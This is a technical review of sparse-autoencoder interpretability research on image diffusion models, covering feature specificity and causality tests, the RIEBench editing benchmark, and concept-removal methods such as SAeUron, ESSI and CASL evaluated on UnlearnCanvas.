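Surkov and colleagues tested all three properties at down.2.1, the block that Paint With Ember uses. They first had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a caption for each feature. They gave it five images in which the feature was inactive, a series in which the feature's strength rose step by step, and the five images that activated the feature most, along with copies with the inactive regions covered in white. Some captions are precise, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", while others are vague, such as "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". GPT-4o's captions were unsatisfactory for three other blocks, where the features have subtler effects.

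One measure of specificity doesn't need captions, so Surkov and colleagues could apply it to all four blocks. For each feature in a sample, they took ten random images from the 5% that activated it most and computed the average CLIP similarity between pairs. They did the same for neurons, the individual units inside each block.

| Block | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
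| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random images score 0.57, and images generated from the same prompt score 0.89. The SAE also beat principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, which scored at most 0.66, at down.2.1. However, CLIP compares whole pictures, so it probably underrates features for small details, such as a shirt collar shared by two otherwise different pictures. The test also provides little evidence about weak activity, because it uses only the strongest 5%.

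For down.2.1, the images that most strongly activated a feature had an average similarity of 0.21 to its caption, compared with 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for images that SDXL Turbo generated from the caption.

To measure sensitivity, Surkov and colleagues searched 1.5 million prompts for the 100 closest to each feature's caption, generated the images and counted how many activated the feature. The average feature was active somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with 6% of random images, and covered more than a tenth of the picture in 40% of them. To explain why features were sometimes inactive, they suggest that some captions may be inaccurate and that SDXL Turbo sometimes ignores part of a prompt. Absorption, in which a general feature stays off when a more specific one activates instead, could have the same effect.

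These gaps matter less for NMF than for a user who searches the dictionary for "dog" and expects the results to select every dog. NMF starts from whatever features are active in the given picture, so it can build a dog factor without a "dog" feature that is active on every dog.

To test whether a feature produces what its caption describes, the researchers gave SDXL Turbo an empty prompt, switched off every other feature at down.2.1, and compared the resulting picture with the caption. The average similarity was 0.19, close to the 0.21 for the images that activated the feature most. This is good evidence because GPT-4o wrote the captions without access to the single-feature pictures. On a scale where random images score 0 and images generated from the caption score 100, single-feature pictures score about 54 and the strongest natural images about 69. But the standard deviation across features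 was 0.04, so a feature one standard deviation below average has a similarity of 0.15, not far above that of a random picture.

An empty prompt is also an easy test, since no other content can interfere with the feature's effect. Surkov and colleagues examined a fuller scene, looking at the nine most active features per block while SDXL Turbo drew a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue. Suppressing one down.2.1 feature removed the strings of lights, suppressing another removed the umbrellas, and suppressing a third changed the type of suit. Feature 2881 was also active on the suit, but the other images that activated it most strongly showed costumed characters in festive scenes. Someone who saw only the sloth image would probably have labeled the feature "suit". The language model that labels Paint With Ember's factors has the same problem, since each factor comes from one picture.

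### What each block contributes

Several mid.0 features reliably marked a recognisable place in the sloth picture, such as the neck, the chest or the lower right of a face. But changing them altered the picture so subtly that Surkov and colleagues still describe the block's role as unclear. In up.0.0, features for suit buttons, collars and animal jaws had the effects suggested by the images that activated them most strongly, but one for pavilions didn't. Up.0.0 features seem to have little influence without suitable features in neighbouring blocks.

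Surkov and colleagues compared the blocks in two more ways. They computed each feature's average colour over the regions where it was active, then measured how far individual pixels were from that average. The mean distance was 73.8 for up.0.1, the block they associate with colour and texture, and between 84.7 and 86.3 for the other blocks, so up.0.1's features somewhat favour regions of uniform colour. Its single-feature pictures also had a similarity of 0.20 to the word "texture", compared with 0.18 for photographs of real textures.

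They also measured how far edits spread. They multiplied a feature's existing activity and compared the average pixel change inside its active area with the change outside it, on the scale from 0 to 765. With five times the feature's own strength added, the changes were:

| Block | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 101 | 79 |
| mid.0 | 33 | 15 |
| up.0.0 | 64 | 23 |
| up.0.1 | 69 | 22 |

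(The published table's two column labels are presumably swapped by mistake, since they contradict the accompanying text.) At down.2.1, regions where the feature was absent changed about three quarters as much as regions where it was present. These edits are extreme, raising a feature to six times its normal strength, and milder ones would presumably disturb less. But the comparison between blocks suggests that Paint With Ember works at the block where edits are hardest to contain. A factor consists of the same kind of directions, so drawing a neater region around it won't solve this problem.

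### RIEBench

Surkov and colleagues built the benchmark RIEBench to test how useful features are for editing, because pictures of single features don't show this. It transfers features from one picture into another while SDXL Turbo generates the second. Each test uses the same starting noise for two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and "a cute little bunny with big eyes". In this example, the aim is to generate from the bunny prompt but bring in the pig.

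Grounded SAM2, the segmentation program mentioned earlier, outlines the pig and the bunny. If $s_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$ inside an outline, the score for transferring it is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{s_i^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_i^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{bunny}}}$$

If a snout feature makes up 8% of all feature strength in the pig and 0% in the bunny, its score is 0.08. A long-ears feature that makes up 0% and 6% scores −0.06, and a big-eyes feature that makes up 5% of both scores 0. The program adds the features with the highest scores, here the snout, and for most kinds of edit subtracts those with the lowest, here the ears. It leaves the eyes unchanged. Since one edit can transfer 160 features at once, RIEBench tests groups at least as much as single features. It finds a group by contrasting two pictures, whereas NMF groups features that occur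 together in the same picture.

The prompts come from PIEBench, an earlier image-editing benchmark. Surkov and colleagues took the first 50 examples in each of nine categories and checked by hand that both pictures showed what they should and that the outlines were right. This left 296 of 450 examples, ranging from 20 in the category for changing a pose to 47 in the one for changing the style. The selection makes the test fairer to the features, but it removes cases in which a user would have trouble.

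A successful edit raises the picture's CLIP similarity to the pig prompt while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original bunny picture small. LPIPS estimates how different two images look by comparing their activations in a vision network, and identical images score 0. Surkov and colleagues compared SAE features with each block's 51,200 neurons and with a simple form of steering that adds all of the pig's activations and subtracts the bunny's. They report the results only as curves, without summary numbers. In eight of the nine categories, steering with SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than using neurons or whole activations did, for the same amount of change to the picture.

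Deleting objects was the exception. When the program removed a laptop from in front of a lion, for example, the laptop could reappear elsewhere in the picture. Surkov and colleagues call this failure common. It is to be expected, because the prompt still mentions the laptop and the later blocks still use the prompt. An editor that erases a factor would have the same problem if the prompt named the object, which is another reason to restrict prompts to style.

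Surkov and colleagues call the baseline of steering with whole activations highly effective, which qualifies the result. As they transferred more features, the SAE edits approached this baseline, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error. The advantage of SAE features therefore seems to be that they allow part of an activation to be transferred without the rest.

The selected features tended to come from different blocks depending on the type of edit, which suggests that the blocks specialise. Most came from up.0.1 when the edit changed colour, material, background or style. Block up.0.0 contributed the most when the edit added, deleted or changed objects, or changed content or pose. Few came from mid.0 or down.2.1. The low number from down.2.1 surprised Surkov and colleagues because its features had strong effects when they used them by hand.

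The score $\gamma_i$ may explain this surprising result, because it measures how differently a feature is active in the two pictures, not how much the feature changes either of them. A pig and a bunny generated from the same noise and almost the same prompt are likely to share most of their composition, so few down.2.1 features would score highly. The count is therefore poor evidence that down.2.1 has little causal effect. It also isn't evidence against Goodfire's choice of block, because users of Paint With Ember build the composition themselves, while RIEBench keeps it nearly constant.

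### From one step to many

Surkov and colleagues trained all these SAEs on one-step images, but RIEBench used SDXL Turbo with four steps. Before running the benchmark, they tested the SAEs on 100 random images at each denoising step, both in four-step SDXL Turbo and in the original SDXL with 20 steps. The SAEs with $k = 160$ captured a large share of the variance throughout. After the first few steps, the set of active features changed little from one step to the next. The SDXL result is notable because SDXL is a different model, though SDXL Turbo inherited its weights.

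Edits also transferred to generation with 25 steps. In a series of examples, an edit applied throughout changed the picture most, and one that began later left more of the original intact. Features from up.0.1 took effect later in the process than those from down.2.1. The transfer suggests that an editor could compute factors from a quick one-step preview and reuse them when generating a better image with more steps. However, the evidence on edits consists of selected images, so it doesn't show how often a transferred edit works.

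### Two labelling models and a dictionary of data points

FLUX.1 is a larger and newer generator, a transformer with 12 billion parameters and no U-Net. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on 256 × 256 pixel images that FLUX.1 Schnell, the fast version, generated in a single step. They focused on layer 18, about halfway through the model's parameters.

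Shabalin and colleagues' first SAEs for FLUX captured over 60% of the variance in its activations, but more than 99% of the features were never active. A few dozen directions account for most of that variance, and the SAEs had learned mainly those. The researchers then rescaled the activations so that every direction varied equally, which cut the share of inactive features to below 30%. High captured variance therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has a rich enough set of features to group into factors.

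The test of what features mean uses two copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, one as an explainer and the other as a judge. The explainer looks at the images that activate a feature most, with the active areas painted blue, and describes what they have in common. The judge then scores from 0 to 1 how well that description fits the blue areas of a single image. Its instructions tell it to be very critical and to give vague descriptions low scores, which discourages calling everything a "texture".

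The comparison covered SAE features, neurons and a second type of dictionary called ITDA, which uses activations from pictures as its entries rather than learning directions by training. ITDA reconstructs each new activation from the existing entries and adds the activation to the dictionary if the error is above a threshold. Building the dictionary takes minutes, and a user can trace any entry back to the image patch it came from. ITDA also generally reconstructed activations better than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size.

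SAE features and ITDA entries had similar interpretability scores, generally higher than those of neurons, though a few neurons scored extremely well. Shabalin and colleagues show the scores as histograms without averages. When they looked at examples, they found a difference that was not visible in the scores. ITDA entries mostly represented general properties such as colours, textures and regions, while SAE features covered more of the picture and more often represented concrete things such as hats and faces. The SAE is therefore the better starting point for moving a specific object, such as a hat.

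The pipeline tests only whether a feature's strong activations are specific to its description. The judge checks whether the blue area fits the description, so a "hat" feature that doesn't activate on half of all hats could still score perfectly. Shabalin and colleagues also warn that the pipeline may favour simple regularities such as colour, and they didn't measure whether the pictures changed as the descriptions would predict.

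Shabalin and colleagues tried steering by adding a feature's direction to a rectangle of patches, and the effect often matched the images that activated the feature. But the effect depended on the prompt. A feature for anime style worked with the prompt "A cartoon" but not with "A person". They suspect that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless earlier layers have already prepared a related picture. Subtracting features sometimes worked, but it removed only small details and needed much more complex prompts.

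Surkov and colleagues, who also trained an SAE on layer 18 of FLUX Schnell, report high-quality results when they add the feature after every layer from 18 onward. In their examples, this worked even in the 25-step version, FLUX Dev. Part of the weakness may therefore come from steering at a single layer, because later layers can override the change. This is a guess, since the two SAEs differ in other ways and neither study compares the two injection methods directly.

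### A dictionary built from object outlines

A language model that summarises a few dozen pictures can miscount objects or get their positions wrong. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) therefore labelled features by comparing their activity with object outlines in 40,000 generated pictures. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older U-Net model, with 50 denoising steps, and trained separate SAEs for three blocks and for the beginning, middle and end of the process.

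Tinaz and colleagues label features using three vision programs. RAM, an image tagger, lists what is in a finished picture. Grounding DINO, a detector, finds each item on the list, and SAM, a segmentation program, draws its outline. The researchers then take each feature's map for the same picture, scale it so that its maximum is 1, and count every patch above 0.1 as active. They compare the active patches with each outline. If the patches in both make up more than 50% of the patches in either, they add the object's name to the feature's entry in a concept dictionary. An entry can contain several names, such as "field", "pasture" and "football field".

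Within a picture, overlap falls if a feature misses part of an object or is active outside it, so it measures both sensitivity and specificity. It doesn't account for dogs in pictures where the feature is inactive. The rule, as Tinaz and colleagues state it, sets no minimum number of matching pictures, so a few chance matches may add an unrelated word.

The 50% rule strongly favours features as large as whole objects. Suppose a dog covers 12 patches in the middle block's 8 × 8 grid. A feature active in 10 patches, 8 of them on the dog, overlaps by 8/14, or 57%, and gets the label "dog". A muzzle feature active in 3 patches, all on the dog, overlaps by only 3/12, or 25%, so it doesn't get that label. It gets the label "muzzle" only if the tagger lists muzzles and SAM outlines them. NMF would tend to group the muzzle with the rest of the dog as long as other features link them.

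Some features matched no object. They were active only along borders or in corners, whatever the picture showed, much like the position features that Goodfire removes before factorising. Tinaz and colleagues suggest that a TopK SAE, which must use $k$ features at every location, makes up the number with these when it finds fewer than $k$ meaningful ones. In SDXL Turbo this can be only part of the explanation, because position could be recovered from the activations themselves with linear probes.

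To steer an object, Tinaz and colleagues look up every feature whose entry contains its name and treat the resulting set $C$ as a group. To confine the object to a region $S$, they change the block's update $\Delta_p$ in each patch:

$$\Delta'_p=\begin{cases}\Delta_p+\beta\,\lVert z_p\rVert\sum_{c\in C} d_c & \text{if } p\in S\\[4pt] \Delta_p-\sum_{c\in C} d_c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_p$ is the patch's vector of feature strengths, and scaling by its length lets the same $\beta$ work for different objects. This is not quite the same as setting the features to the chosen strength inside the region and to zero outside, although Tinaz and colleagues present the two as equivalent. Removing a feature requires subtracting its current strength. After the second line, a feature at strength 5 would still be at 4, and an absent one would become negative.

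Every feature in such a group has the same weight. If the feature directions are perpendicular and have length one, a group of nine pushes an activation three times as far as a single feature at the same $\beta$. An NMF factor can preserve the proportions of features in a picture of a dog. But the label-based group draws on thousands of pictures, so it doesn't include lawn features just because one dog was pictured on a lawn.

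### Layout first, style later

Tinaz and colleagues also used the dictionary to test how early the model determines where objects will go. For each patch, they took the most active features and averaged the word vectors of their dictionary entries. Word vectors place words with related meanings near each other, so they marked the patches whose average was close enough to a noun from the prompt. They then compared the marked area with the object's outline in the finished picture, for 5,000 new prompts.

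The overlap in the middle block was already about 0.26 at the first of the 50 steps, when the model's estimate of the final image still showed nothing recognisable. Two areas of equal size with that overlap share about 41% of their patches. Accuracy rose until halfway through the process and then levelled off.

The overlap of 0.26 is striking, but Tinaz and colleagues don't give the baseline needed to interpret it. Marking the entire picture as "church" would achieve the same overlap whenever the church fills 26% of it. The published examples show regions in roughly the right places, and the later rise in accuracy shows that the method can detect layout. Comparing each prediction with the outline from a different picture of the same object would show how much of the 0.26 depends on matching the layout of the specific picture.

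Interventions give stronger evidence. Tinaz and colleagues divided the generation process into early, middle and final stages and tried to confine ten kinds of object, including dogs, apples and cars, to each quarter of the picture. They also added one feature across the whole picture to try to impose three styles or settings (cartoon, painting, and sea and sand) on images from 1,000 prompts.

| | Early | Middle | Final |
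|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the intended quarter | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Style edits with higher CLIP similarity to the target | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| Average rise in similarity | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| LPIPS distance from the original | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

(The paper's text swaps the early and final success rates for style; these figures follow its table.) By chance, an object would land in the correct quarter 25% of the time, so positioning works well early and hardly at all later. In the middle stage, an attempt to move a book to the top left turned a teacup there into a book and left the original book where it was. The network could still change what an object was after its location was fixed.

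Style edits in the early stage rearranged the scene without giving it the intended look. In the middle stage they changed the look and mostly preserved the layout, and in the final stage they altered only fine texture. The success criterion is lenient because it counts any rise in similarity, which a random change would produce about half the time. The 69% and 78% success rates are therefore less impressive than they seem, but the 93% rate, with its much larger average rise, is convincing.

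The positioning test doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because Tinaz and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle one and 1,000 in the final one. They also used the segmentation model only to check where the centre of the predicted object lay, not whether the picture looked good. Still, the layout predictions independently suggest that objects' positions are settled by the middle of the process.

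When SDXL Turbo runs in one step, it has no later steps in which to add style. Surkov and colleagues propose that it instead follows the same order across its layers, with composition in down.2.1 and colour, texture and style in up.0.1. For an editor that uses more steps, the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 suggest moving a dog factor in the first steps and changing the style to watercolour later. Both studies found that features stay active after they can no longer move things, which is another reason not to assume that a feature that detects a concept can also control it.

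### Labelling features by what they change

If a feature's effect can differ from its activity, it makes sense to label the feature by its effect. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Activation to Intervention* for DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, two networks that analyse images rather than generate them. They changed a feature's strength in the patches where it was most active, kept the rest of the activation, and used a separately trained decoder to turn the result back into a picture. One feature was active on pale tail feathers of birds, but the images alone could equally have suggested the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Raising the feature made the tail whiter, which showed that the label should describe the pale colour.

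To measure the benefit, they chose pairs of similar images in which one activated a feature much more than the other, and asked the language model GPT-5.6-Terra to pick that image. Guessing would be right half the time. On a dataset of North American birds with DINOv3, the model was right 62.8% of the time when given a text description of the feature and 66.3% when given the images that activated it most. Adding weakly activating images raised this to 73.0%, and also adding the pictures from the interventions raised it to 74.8%. Interventions helped in seven of eight such comparisons, but by less than two percentage points each time. Contrasting examples helped more and took almost no effort to collect.

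The same study casts some doubt on the measures used for image generators. Across descriptions written from these different kinds of evidence, CLIP scores ranged only from 0.202 to 0.204 and overlap scores from 0.232 to 0.248, while the share of correct answers ranged from 63.4% to 72.9% for the same sets of images. A CLIP score can show that a feature is related to birds without showing whether the description is right about the tail. The problem is probably smaller for the everyday objects that Surkov and colleagues and Tinaz and colleagues studied, but their scores may still fail to reflect errors in finer details.

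Gu and colleagues also ran each edited picture through the encoder again to check whether the target feature had changed in the intended direction. Single patch features did so in only 64.4% of cases, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Features that describe the whole image, which they steered through groups of patch features, did so in 87.0% of cases. This is encouraging for grouping, but the two figures concern different targets, and they built each group specifically to influence its target. Some failures may also come from the decoder rather than the feature.

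A related experiment shows why the test has to include the picture. At one setting, pushing patches directly along the gradient of a target feature raised that feature by 342.5 inside the network. But the picture degraded so much that, after decoding and re-encoding, the feature was 18.5 below its starting value. At the same setting, a group of 256 features raised the target by only 99.8 inside the network, but the target was still 33.9 above its starting value after decoding and re-encoding.

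### Applying the tests to NMF factors

Tests of single features can't show what a factor does. Several features might have little effect separately but a clear effect together, or a factor might combine well-understood features in proportions that produce nothing recognisable. Most of the tests can be used on factors, but they need some changes because each factor belongs to one picture.

Comparing factor maps with object outlines, as proposed earlier for Paint With Ember, would test whether a factor is specific to its object within a picture. The 50% threshold of Tinaz and colleagues is more reasonable here than for single features, because a factor is supposed to cover a whole object. To test specificity across pictures, one could compare the factor's mixture of features with the feature strengths of every patch in a large image collection and inspect the closest matches. If the factor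 is labelled "dog" but the closest matches are all golden retrievers, the label is too broad.

To measure sensitivity, one could generate 50 pictures of dogs on lawns from different starting noise, factorise each, and count how often some factor overlaps with the dog. This shows how reliably the method finds dogs, which matters more to a user than whether a dog factor from one picture also matches the dogs in the other pictures.

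RIEBench needs the least adaptation to test causality. The program would factorise the pig picture, select the factors that lie mostly inside the pig's outline, and transfer those instead of the highest-scoring features. Transferring the same features with equal weights, as Tinaz and colleagues do, would show whether NMF's proportions matter. A second comparison would transfer the pig's whole activation. If the factors did no better than that, they would let the user adjust what is transferred but would not improve the transfer.

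The positioning test suits Paint With Ember especially well. A program could drag a dog factor to each quarter of the picture and use a segmentation model to check where the dog appears. It should also check that only one dog is left, because objects often reappeared in their old place in RIEBench, and a check based only on the centre of the outline could miss this. Labels should be handled the way Gu and colleagues handled features. The model that names a factor could be shown the picture with the factor at half and at double strength, which could reveal that a "galloping horse" factor mostly controls the dust around the hooves.

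## Selecting the features of a named concept

NMF finds groups of features first, and a language model names them afterwards. Someone who wants an image generator to stop drawing horses already has the name and needs the matching features. The concept dictionary of Tinaz and colleagues can supply them, but only after someone has labelled the whole SAE. Other methods search for one concept at a time. The best-known method comes from research on unlearning, which tries to stop a trained model from producing certain content, such as nudity or a living artist's style. Success is easier to measure in unlearning than in painting, because a classifier can check whether the images still contain a horse.

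### A feature's share of the activation

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ranked the features by how much more they contribute to images of a concept than to other images. If $\mu_i(c)$ is the average strength of feature $i$ over images of concept $c$, and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ its average over images of other concepts, the score is

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)}-\frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}$$

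Each fraction is the feature's share of all activation in one set of images. RIEBench uses the same kind of difference to transfer a pig into a picture of a bunny, but compares only two pictures.

Suppose a horse-coat feature makes up 30% of the activation in horse pictures and 2% elsewhere, a mane feature 10% and 0%, and a grass feature 40% and 10%. Their scores are 0.28, 0.10 and 0.30. The grass feature ranks first because horse pictures often contain grass. This could happen in practice, since one of Cywiński and Deja's prompts describes a wild horse galloping across a prairie.

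Cywiński and Deja compute the scores separately for each denoising step and keep only the features above a very high percentile. This leaves a single feature for each style and an average of 1.9 for each object. Goodfire, by contrast, estimates that a "dog" unit in its editor needs dozens of features. The difference is probably due in part to the training data. Cywiński and Deja trained their SAEs on pictures of just 20 kinds of object, so a dictionary of 20,480 entries had room for a feature as broad as "horse". Their task is also easier, since disrupting the image of a horse takes fewer features than generating one.

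To remove the concept, the program changes the strength $f_i$ of each selected feature to

$$f_i'=\gamma\,\mu_i(c)\,f_i \qquad \text{wherever } f_i \text{ exceeds its average over all images}$$

with a negative $\gamma$. A feature with an average of 0.5 and a strength of 4 in some patch ends up at −10 when $\gamma=-5$. Pushing it below zero goes further than switching it off, which later layers might undo. The program also adds back the part of the activation that the SAE missed. Cywiński and Deja tuned $\gamma$ and the percentile for each object on validation images, and the best $\gamma$ ranged from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for cats.

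### What UnlearnCanvas measures

The 20 objects come from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for unlearning in image generators. It combines them with 50 artistic styles, and provides one classifier that recognises the object in a picture and another that recognises the style. When a method removes horses, the benchmark reports three figures:

- Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of pictures from horse prompts in which the classifier no longer recognises a horse.
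- In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of pictures of other objects in which it still recognises the right object.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the share of those other pictures in which the style classifier still recognises the right style.

When a method removes a style, objects and styles swap roles.

SAeUron averaged 97.9% over the three figures for styles, the best of ten methods. For objects it averaged 83.7% and came second to SalUn, which retrains some of the generator's weights and averaged 94.3%. SAeUron's weakest figure for objects was a CRA of 76.8%, so its edits affected more than the object. The other methods' results come from the benchmark's paper.

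UA counts any picture that the classifier doesn't label a horse as a success, even one so full of artefacts that nothing is recognisable. UA can also be low when the object is gone. When Cywiński and Deja attacked their own method with prompts optimised to bring the removed objects back, UA fell sharply, but the objects were still missing from the pictures they show. No other object had replaced them, so the classifier's labels were close to random and sometimes matched the removed object. CLIP similarity to the object's name barely rose, from 0.233 to 0.240.

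A concept's name is also of little use if the dictionary has no feature for that concept. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on half of the styles, their method removed those styles in 99.8% of pictures and the styles left out of training in 51.0%.

### Replacing generated images with probes

Choosing the number of features and the strength in SAeUron takes a lot of compute, because each combination has to be tested on newly generated pictures. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, proposes a search that needs less compute because it trains linear probes on stored activations instead. The study uses one-step SDXL Turbo and the SAEs of Surkov and colleagues, so its results are directly relevant to down.2.1, the block that Paint With Ember uses.

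For each concept, ESSI generates 25 pictures from templates such as "a horse in the jungle". The segmentation model SAM 3 outlines the horse, and a patch counts as horse if more than half of its pixels lie inside the outline. ESSI then ranks the features with SAeUron's score, but averages their strengths only inside the outlines. In the example above, the grass feature drops out and the coat feature ranks first.

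Next, ESSI has to decide how many of the top features to keep. It trains a probe to tell horse patches from the other patches of the same pictures, using all 5,120 features, and measures its accuracy on held-out pictures. It then looks for the smallest number $k$, up to 64, for which a probe limited to the top $k$ features keeps 95% of that accuracy:

$$k=\min\{k' : \text{acc}(\text{top } k')\ \ge\ 0.95\cdot\text{acc}(\text{all})\}$$

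If the full probe classifies 96% of patches correctly, the smaller one has to reach 91.2%. ESSI finds $k$ by binary search. It tests a value near the middle of the range, then continues in the lower half if the probe passes and in the upper half if it fails, so it needs only six or seven probes. This assumes that accuracy never falls as features are added.

The 95% rule can be too lenient for small objects. If a horse fills only 10% of the patches, a probe that always predicts "no horse" is right 90% of the time. If the full probe reaches 94% accuracy, the target is 95% of that, or 89.3%, so any single feature would pass. Baker describes no correction for this.

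For removal, ESSI uses SAeUron's formula in every patch, without the threshold. To choose $\gamma$, it trains another probe on the raw activations. This probe can also detect a horse through features outside the group. ESSI takes the held-out patches that the probe classifies as horse, calculates the edit's effect on them, and picks the weakest $\gamma$ between 0 and −50 that leaves at most 5% of them still classified as horse. If no value meets this limit, it uses −50.

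The same group can insert a horse into another picture. ESSI adds its decoder directions in the patches of an object that is already there, such as a bear:

$$x'_p=x_p+\alpha\sum_{i\in I}\nu_i\,d_i$$

Here $I$ is the group and $\nu_i$ is feature $i$'s average strength over the SAE's training data. ESSI can also use a probe to choose $\alpha$, taking the weakest value at which the probe classifies 95% of the patches as horse, or it can reuse the removal strength with its sign reversed. The proportions are a weak point because they reflect how common each feature is in pictures generally, so a mane feature that is rare overall gets little weight even if it is strong on every horse.

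### Results for twenty objects

Baker tested five methods on SDXL Turbo with the UnlearnCanvas objects. The released style classifier recognised 6% of styles in a sample of 100 SDXL Turbo pictures, so Baker retrained both classifiers. The retrained style classifier recognised 96%. For each object removal, the program regenerated 1,000 pictures from the same starting noise, one for each combination of object and style. Fifty of these should lose their object, and the other 950 should keep theirs.

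The summary score for removal is the average of UA and IRA. An edit that changes nothing has a UA of about 0 and an IRA of about 1, so it scores about 0.5. Pure noise also scores about 0.5.

The score for insertion is the editing precision ratio (EPR), which compares changes in the object classifier's raw scores:

$$\text{EPR}=\frac{\text{average absolute change in the score for the target}}{\text{average absolute change in the scores for all other objects}}$$

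At an EPR of 1, the edit changes the score for "horse" no more than the score for a typical unrelated object. Because the ratio uses absolute changes, a picture that became less like a horse would also raise it. The bear's falling score also counts as damage, even though the edit targets the bear's patches.

Besides SAeUron and ESSI, the comparison includes two probing methods from work on language models. Adaptive thresholding repeatedly retrains a probe, dropping the features with the smallest weights each time. Optimal sparse probing looks for the best classifier that uses at most eight features. The fifth method, CASL, learns an edit for each concept. "Searched" strengths come from a grid search for the best removal score, and the insertion test reuses them with the sign reversed.

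| Method | Removal, probe strength | Removal, searched strength | Insertion, probe strength | Insertion, searched strength | Operations to select features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 0.850 | 0.960 | 2.592 | 2.476 | 250 quadrillion |
| ESSI | 0.833 | 0.911 | 1.994 | 2.641 | 27.8 trillion |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.830 | 0.845 | 2.481 | 2.520 | 27.8 trillion |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.830 | 0.804 | 1.860 | 1.882 | 27.9 trillion |
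| CASL | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.536 | 0.510 | 56.3 quadrillion |

SAeUron removes objects best, and ESSI has the highest insertion score. ESSI needs about 9,000 times fewer operations than SAeUron to select a concept's features, because SAeUron's search tries eight group sizes at seven strengths on 980 prompts, generating 54,880 images per concept.

But ESSI's two best scores, 0.911 and 2.641, take more computation than that, because both use strengths found by a search that requires another 30.6 quadrillion operations. With the search included, SAeUron needs only about eight times as much computation as ESSI. The low-compute version of ESSI, in which probes choose everything, scores 0.833 and 1.994.

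The small differences in the table mean little, because Baker used a single seed and the insertion scores use only 19 pictures per concept. The search for strengths also used nearly all the test styles, though with differently worded prompts, so the results for every method with a searched strength may be somewhat too good. The same applies to SAeUron's choice of group size.

The results for individual objects are more informative than the averages. With searched strengths, SAeUron's lead over ESSI comes almost entirely from humans (0.869 against 0.510), flowers (0.965 against 0.559) and architecture (0.865 against 0.640). ESSI barely changed the pictures when used to remove humans, so its group was probably too small or contained the wrong features. The selection method hardly matters when the dictionary contains an obvious feature for a concept. For horses, SAeUron and ESSI are practically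 tied at 0.996 and 0.995. For frogs, rabbits and waterfalls, all four methods other than CASL have identical insertion scores at each strength setting, so they almost certainly selected the same features.

Choosing the steering strength with a probe can be unreliable, as it was for birds. ESSI scored 0.510 for removing them with the probe's strength and 0.995 with the strength found by search. The probe's $\gamma$ was apparently zero, because the insertion test that reused it left the pictures unchanged. Switching the features off was enough to stop a probe at down.2.1 from detecting birds, but the prompt still included birds and later blocks generated them. Insertion is also sensitive to strength. The same horse features had an EPR of 0.65 at one strength and 3.84 at another.

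Baker also repeated the comparison at the three other blocks. With searched strengths, ESSI's removal score fell from 0.911 to between 0.714 and 0.846, and its insertion score from 2.641 to between 0.78 and 1.40. This supports Goodfire's choice of down.2.1 for handling objects, even though RIEBench selected few features there.

### Learning an edit for each concept

SAeUron and ESSI look for features that respond to a concept and hope that their decoder directions also produce it. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, learn the direction instead. They freeze the generator and the SAE, and train a linear map from an activation's feature strengths $z$ to a change in the activation:

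$$\Delta h=W_\Delta z+b_\Delta$$

To learn "smiling", the program applies the change, completes the picture and compares it with the original. One part of the loss is low if the picture's CLIP embedding has moved in the direction that leads from a text about the original to a text about a smiling face. The other part penalises changes to pixels. After training, He and colleagues rank the features by the size of their columns in $W_\Delta$ and normally edit with the top one alone:

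$$h'=h+\alpha\, z_j\, w_j$$

The vector $w_j$ is the learned column for feature $j$, not its decoder direction. The feature therefore controls only where the edit applies and how strongly, while training with CLIP determines the content of the edit. A convincing smile in the edited image is evidence that the feature is active in suitable places, but it doesn't show that the feature's decoder direction represents "smile".

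CASL had a higher EPR than five editing methods for all five attributes tested, with 32 face photographs per attribute. Its lead was large for smiling, where it scored 4.47 and the runner-up scored 3.36. For a big nose, youth, beards and blond hair, it led by only 0.03 to 0.13, far less than the spread of about 0.6 to 1.2 in its own scores.

He and colleagues also give a reason not to group features. A classifier using the top feature for smiling was right 67.1% of the time, and one using the top 16 was right 99.3% of the time. But EPR fell as more features were used in the edit. Features that help detect a smile evidently also encode other attributes, which the edit then changes too. ESSI bases its group size on how many features a classifier needs, which may be more than an edit needs.

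In Baker's test, CASL did no better at removal than leaving the pictures alone. At down.2.1, 13 of the 20 objects had an insertion score of exactly zero. A likely reason is that the edit is proportional to $z_j$, so nothing happens where the feature is inactive. A feature that responds to mouths can be used to add a smile because every face has a mouth, but a feature that responds only to horses can't add a horse to a picture of a flame. This doesn't explain the failures at removal. For horses, even the removal edit left the pictures almost unchanged, so training had probably picked a feature that is rarely active on horses. For flowers, the edit at the probe's strength ruined the pictures.

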